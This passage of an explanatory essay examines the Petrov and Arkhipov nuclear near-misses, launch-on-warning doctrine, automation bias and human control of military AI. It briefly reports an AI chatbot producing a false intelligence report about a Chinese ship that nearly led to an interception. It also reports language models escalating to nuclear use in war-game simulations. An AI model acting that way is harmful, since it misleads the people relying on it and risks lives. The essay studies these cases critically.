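Petrov's superiors questioned him intensely. According to RFE/RL, they first praised him and promised a reward, which never came. They later reprimanded him for errors in his paperwork and moved him to another post. He retired early and afterwards had a nervous breakdown. Petrov believed the investigators had wanted to make him a scapegoat for a system the military had rushed into service. In 2004 he gave the Moscow News another explanation for the missing reward, saying that if the army had decorated him, someone would have had to take the blame, above all the system's designers. A semi-official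 Russian history lends this some support. It describes a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the chief designer, though it dates the incident to July.

### From a warning to a launch

The popular story assumes that Soviet leaders were ready to launch on warning, that is, to fire their missiles before any American warhead had landed. In a post for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig argued that this assumption is false. He describes the route from Petrov's post to a launch as follows:

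1. The satellite centre at Serpukhov-15 sent its warning, and the duty officer's assessment, to the command post of the early-warning army.
2. That command post added its own assessment and informed the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces.
3. The Air Defence Forces informed the command centre of the General Staff, which had the authority to act.
4. The General Staff contacted the country's leaders, probably including the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
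5. The leaders could issue a preliminary command. This made it physically possible to send a launch order, but it launched nothing.
6. They then waited for confirmation of the attack, normally from the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before deciding whether to fire.

On this account, a confirmed satellite warning could at most have led to the preliminary command. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig told Korducki.

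The Soviet Union had practical reasons to wait. It had no radars close to the United States, so radar could not confirm a satellite warning until very late. It also expected enough of its missiles to survive an attack for a devastating reply, so it was under less pressure to fire them early. Podvig's source for much of this is Gennady Khromov, an official who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. In handwritten notes that Podvig published on the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), Khromov wrote that the leadership could order a strike "only after first nuclear explosions" on Soviet soil.

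Russia's UN mission made a broader claim in a press release on 19 January 2006, the day of a UN meeting in honour of Petrov. It said that no single person could start or prevent a nuclear war, because a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several systems, such as radars, satellites and intelligence reports. The government had an obvious interest in reassuring people about its weapons, but the claim is consistent with Podvig's account.

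### The case that it was more dangerous

Other specialists describe Soviet policy differently. Blair (2014), a former American missile officer and leading expert on nuclear command, wrote that the Soviet Union had followed the United States in adopting launch on warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* states that the whole Soviet command system was "built on the principle" of launch on warning.

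Part of the disagreement may come from translation. The Russian term *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* is often translated as "launch on warning", but Khromov insisted that it meant a launch from under attack, after some warheads had landed and while others were still on their way. Even this option was still in development in 1983, since the Soviet Union had just begun to harden its missiles to launch amid nuclear explosions.

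Podvig has been less categorical elsewhere, so translation does not settle everything. In *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (2006), he treated launch on warning as an option that both countries had kept, and in his 2025 paper he accepted that the Soviet system technically allowed it. In 2000 he and his co-authors thought it was unclear how launch authority was arranged in 1983. His later confidence rests largely on the accounts of a few well-placed insiders, which no released Soviet order from that night confirms.

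Blair's stronger argument is about the leaders' state of mind. Bright Star Sound's *Skepticism*, a web page that reproduces the Russian press release and disputes it, quotes him as saying that the Soviet system in 1983 was "geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly to it". It also quotes Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, who thought the danger was that Soviet leaders might attack first. Frightened leaders could have departed from a procedure written in calmer years. But the National Security Archive, which rejects the idea that the war scare was imaginary, found no evidence that a Soviet launch was "imminent" even during Able Archer 83, the NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow that November. On balance, a launch on 26 September was very unlikely whatever Petrov said. A preliminary command was a more realistic danger, since Podvig himself says the threshold for issuing one was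 not prohibitively high.

Petrov thought his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm had they been on duty, and that nobody above them would have questioned it. Earlier Soviet incidents suggest otherwise. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site ran a simulated Chinese attack to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The warning reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about thirty missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert, and the staff at all but one recognised the mistake. Soviet officers were evidently used to faulty equipment, although those in the earlier incidents did not have to judge an alarm in the autumn of 1983.

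## Do the two cases show that human judgment prevents catastrophe?

Petrov knew things that Oko's computer could not take into account, such as the system's faults and how odd an attack with only five missiles would be. Arkhipov, in Ketov's account, looked at the American ships around B-59 and understood that they were signalling rather than attacking. People who say that human judgment prevents catastrophe usually mean roughly that a person can draw on knowledge from outside the task and notice when a situation is not the one the rule-makers had in mind.

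Honouring Arkhipov and Petrov does not require proof that either man prevented a war. If the possible loss is large enough, even a modest chance that he prevented it is reason for great honour.

### How much is in "saved the world"?

To say that someone saved the world is to make a counterfactual claim, a claim about what would have happened had one thing been different. It has three parts, which multiply:

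chance of having averted all-out war = (chance that the act would have gone ahead without him) × (chance that it would then have led to nuclear use) × (chance that nuclear use would have escalated to all-out war)

Suppose there was a 0.5 chance that Savitsky would have gone ahead with an attack without Arkhipov, a 0.3 chance that the nuclear torpedo would then have exploded among the American ships, and a 0.5 chance that the two countries would then have escalated. The chance of all three would be 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075. These values are guesses that only illustrate the method.

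On these numbers, there was a more than 90% chance of avoiding all-out war whatever Arkhipov did, so "saved the world" is too strong. But a 7.5% chance of nuclear war is still large. According to Sherwin, Kennedy told his press secretary during the crisis that a mistake of his could kill 200 million people. Multiplying that by 0.075 gives an expected 15 million lives saved, and very few people have ever done anything on that scale.

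The factors look different for Petrov. He believed that his colleagues would have reported an attack, which would make the first factor high. The third is also high, because Soviet missiles fired on a false warning would have hit the United States itself. Podvig and Blair disagree mainly about the second, whether Soviet leaders would have fired before anything had exploded. If the chance of that was one in a thousand, the product is at most one in a thousand, which on Kennedy's figure is still an expected loss of up to 200,000 lives.

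In Ketov's version, the signalling officer who blocked the stairway may have been as necessary as Arkhipov, so by this calculation he would deserve as much credit, but nobody proposes a prize for him. People honour good judgment as well as good results, which is reasonable for a prize committee. But someone designing a command system can't rely on a blocked stairway or a calm colleague being there next time.

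### The doubters who were wrong

Arkhipov and Petrov are famous because they were right. Other officers have doubted true warnings or trusted their own judgment over a working machine, and a fair test of whether human judgment prevents catastrophe has to include them.

On 7 December 1941, two privates at a radar station on Oahu reported a large group of aircraft approaching Hawaii. Kermit Tyler, the lieutenant who took the call, knew that American bombers were due from California, assumed the radar had detected them, and told the men not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to Pearl Harbor. Tyler had reasoned much as Petrov did. The equipment was new, an attack seemed unlikely, and he had an innocent explanation based on information the radar could not provide.

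In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite this as a case in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment. The system's data showed the airliner climbing, while men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them.

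Sherwin writes that on the same day as the events on B-59, a Soviet commander in Cuba, badgered by Fidel Castro, fired a missile without Moscow's authorisation and killed the American pilot Rudolph Anderson. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff then urged Kennedy to bomb the missile site. Like Arkhipov and Petrov, the commander acted on his own judgment, but he made the crisis worse.

These cases refute the general claim that people judge better than machines. A narrower claim still holds, because wrongly dismissing a warning and wrongly confirming one had different consequences. If Petrov had dismissed a real attack, Soviet radars would have detected the warheads some minutes later, and according to Podvig, the leaders meant to wait for explosions anyway. Confirming a false attack might have helped to start a war. The reverse was true for Tyler, because raising the alarm would have done little harm,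 and his mistake left the fleet unprepared. A rule to prefer the mistake that other people can still correct fits both cases and is more useful to an officer than advice to trust his instincts.

### Luck or prudence?

Sherwin draws a bleaker conclusion from B-59. Arkhipov was on that submarine "merely by chance", since he could have sailed on any of the four, and Kennedy and Khrushchev, though cautious, did not control what happened there. In Sherwin's view, crisis managers who do everything right will still fail if they are unlucky, and human survival depends on luck as long as the arsenals exist. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas similarly argues that scholars and officials leave luck out of their accounts of nuclear crises, and so become overconfident that they can control the next one.

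In 2017, Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, reviewed the known close calls and came to nearly the opposite view. He thought that most were much less close than their reputation suggests, and that human prudence and working safeguards are enough to explain the absence of nuclear war without invoking luck.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not show that the risk was low. If the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without a nuclear war would still have been 0.99 to the power of 81, or about 44%.

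Tertrais's view fits the 1983 alarm, because several more command posts stood between Petrov and a launch. Sherwin's fits B-59 better. The heat, exhaustion and silence from Moscow affected everyone on board at once, so the men could not count on one another as independent safeguards. It was lucky that someone as calm as Arkhipov was aboard, although his calm itself was not luck.

### Did either man refuse?

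Refusal describes neither case well, though people often tell both stories as a man saying no to an order or a machine. No witness says Savitsky ordered Arkhipov to do anything. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov told an agitated colleague what he could see, and in Orlov's, he was one of two officers Savitsky consulted.

Petrov came a little closer to a refusal, because his instructions gave priority to the computer's reading. But the early-warning centre had a duty officer so that he could add his own assessment to the computer's. Petrov's statement "I was just doing my job" is accurate on this point, though he did the job unusually well. The little-known special weapons officer on B-130 came closest to a refusal in either story when he told his captain that they could not arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters, but he was following the rules.

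A navy that wanted more men like Arkhipov would train its officers to speak up to an equal or a superior under stress, and to listen when someone else does. Teaching them to disobey might instead produce more men like the missile commander in Cuba.

### Would any algorithm have launched?

Vladimir Putin told Petrov's story while discussing military AI on 1 October 2026 at the Valdai forum, an annual meeting of Russian and foreign policy experts. According to the Russian news site Vesti, he said that any algorithm would have treated the signal as clear grounds for a retaliatory strike, whereas an experienced officer suspected a fault and was right. *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that he also said that day it was essential that nobody ever use weapons of mass destruction.

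Putin was right that Oko's software classified the signal as an attack, but that software had no part in deciding whether to strike. The claim about "any algorithm" is wrong, because a programmer could easily write a rule that ignores an attack of fewer than fifty missiles or waits for radar to confirm it. A computer could also run the Bayesian calculation that makes Petrov's doubt look reasonable. Today's language models could probably list his reasons, if only because so many people have published them.

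A better argument, similar to Putin's, is that programmers have to decide in advance what a system should doubt. The people who built Oko did not foresee the reflection that fooled it. Petrov could take into account his own opinion that the system was not ready, an opinion its designers were unlikely to write into the software.

Putin used the term *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, which the former Soviet official Khromov insisted meant a launch after some warheads had already landed. If Khromov was right, a satellite warning alone could not have been grounds for such a strike, whether a person or a program was deciding. Putin also gave Petrov more credit than Russia's UN mission did in 2006, during Putin's presidency, when it said that no single person could start or prevent a nuclear war.

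### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article from September 2026, describes a false report, produced using AI, that circulated through the US military that spring during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it. Military aircraft had taken off and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials rechecked the intelligence and called off the operation.

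Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the fullest account of the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI to help write this up in the usual format for military intelligence, which seems to have made it look like ordinary, checked work.

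One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war", but that is one person's opinion, and a boarding would have been several steps from any use of nuclear weapons. Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and overlook evidence against it. He argues that people who want a human in the loop are picturing Petrov when they should picture this analyst.

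The description fits the analyst, but it fits the officers who received the report less well, because they may not have known that a chatbot was involved. They trusted a document that looked like all the others. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crisis simulations at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not ask where their data came from. AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder for them to see the source. People still caught this mistake by going back to the original intelligence. Petrov's crew had the satellite picture, while the recipients of the ship report had only its conclusions until someone asked for more.

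### How often do people trust the machine too much?

Experiments give some idea of how common each kind of officer might be. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer.

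People with the least background in AI switched their answer after about 20% of the AI's suggestions. The rate rose to 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more likely to rely on AI. Some of the AI's advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They examined the easier trials, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all these trials and the civilians in 9.0%. The estimated rates for only the trials in which the AI was wrong were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for skill at the task and other differences.

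The study also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure may greatly overstate their distrust of AI. It seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change, because the number of trials roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

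*Black Box Warfare*, a study that Schneier (2026) highlighted in *AI for Military Support*, provides better evidence of distrust. In the study, 2,015 Israeli military personnel worked with a replica of a real AI targeting system. They tended to distrust it, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. If distrust grows with the stakes, officers might well hesitate over a nuclear warning.

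However, an early-warning officer may go for years without seeing a serious error. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Petrov was helped by the unreliability of his warning system. A better system would give fewer false alarms, but its operators would probably be less ready to question the ones that occurred.

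The cadets' results suggest that training helps, although the study did not test the training itself. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the study, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Training an operator also does little if the organisation has already decided how far to trust the machine. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an automated identification error and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. +972 Magazine, cited by Keating, reported that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that proposed targets. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and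 that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, commanders made the important judgment well before any operator saw a target.

### Promises of human control

Simulations give governments a reason to keep AI away from the launch decision. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run the governments of imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts at times, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer models against one another in simulated nuclear crises and found that the taboo on nuclear use did little to restrain them, though all-out attacks were rare. The models were playing national leaders in a game, so the results do not measure how well an AI would recognise a false alarm.

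In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that agreement, an AI could still detect an attack, rate the warning and draft the advice on which a president acts. The United States, Britain and France had promised more in 2022, when they said they would keep human control over the actions critical to informing such a decision as well as those that carry it out. Petrov's job was to inform a decision, so a government could replace him with software without breaking the narrower 2024 agreement.

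Nearly 60 countries had also endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve such systems, so that they understand the systems' limits and are less prone to automation bias.

### What each side would change

One way to get more people like Arkhipov and Petrov, as Tallinn wants, would be to train officers to question warnings and to protect those who do. The Soviet army reprimanded Petrov over his paperwork, which gave his colleagues little encouragement to follow his example. The training would also have to cover the opposite mistake, or officers prepared only for false alarms would be more likely to repeat the error made on the Vincennes. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) also recommend changing how systems are designed and the procedures for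 using them.

People who trust procedures more than individuals would require independent confirmation before anyone acts. The sources have to be separate. After an American strike killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab, Iran, probably because of outdated data, Palantir changed its Maven targeting system to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This could catch some errors, but rechecking the same old data may miss the problem. The Soviet response to the 1983 alarm was better in this respect, because a satellite with a different view of the missile fields would not be affected by glare from the same cloud.

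Another approach is to give leaders more time. A country that expects enough of its weapons to survive an attack can wait for explosions before retaliating, as Podvig says the Soviet Union planned to do, so its decision doesn't depend on any single warning being correct. Supporters of launch on warning object that the country could lose missiles in fixed silos by waiting, and that its leaders might not survive the first strike.

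Fihn and Sherwin would eliminate nuclear weapons. In the earlier calculation, good officers lower the first factor, confirmation and time lower the second, and only disarmament brings the second to zero. Defenders of nuclear deterrence answer that the weapons have also discouraged wars between great powers, and that countries racing to rebuild them in a crisis could be more dangerous than countries that already have them. Even if every government agreed to disarm, the work would take many years, and until it was finished someone would still have to judge, as Petrov did, whether a missile warning was real.
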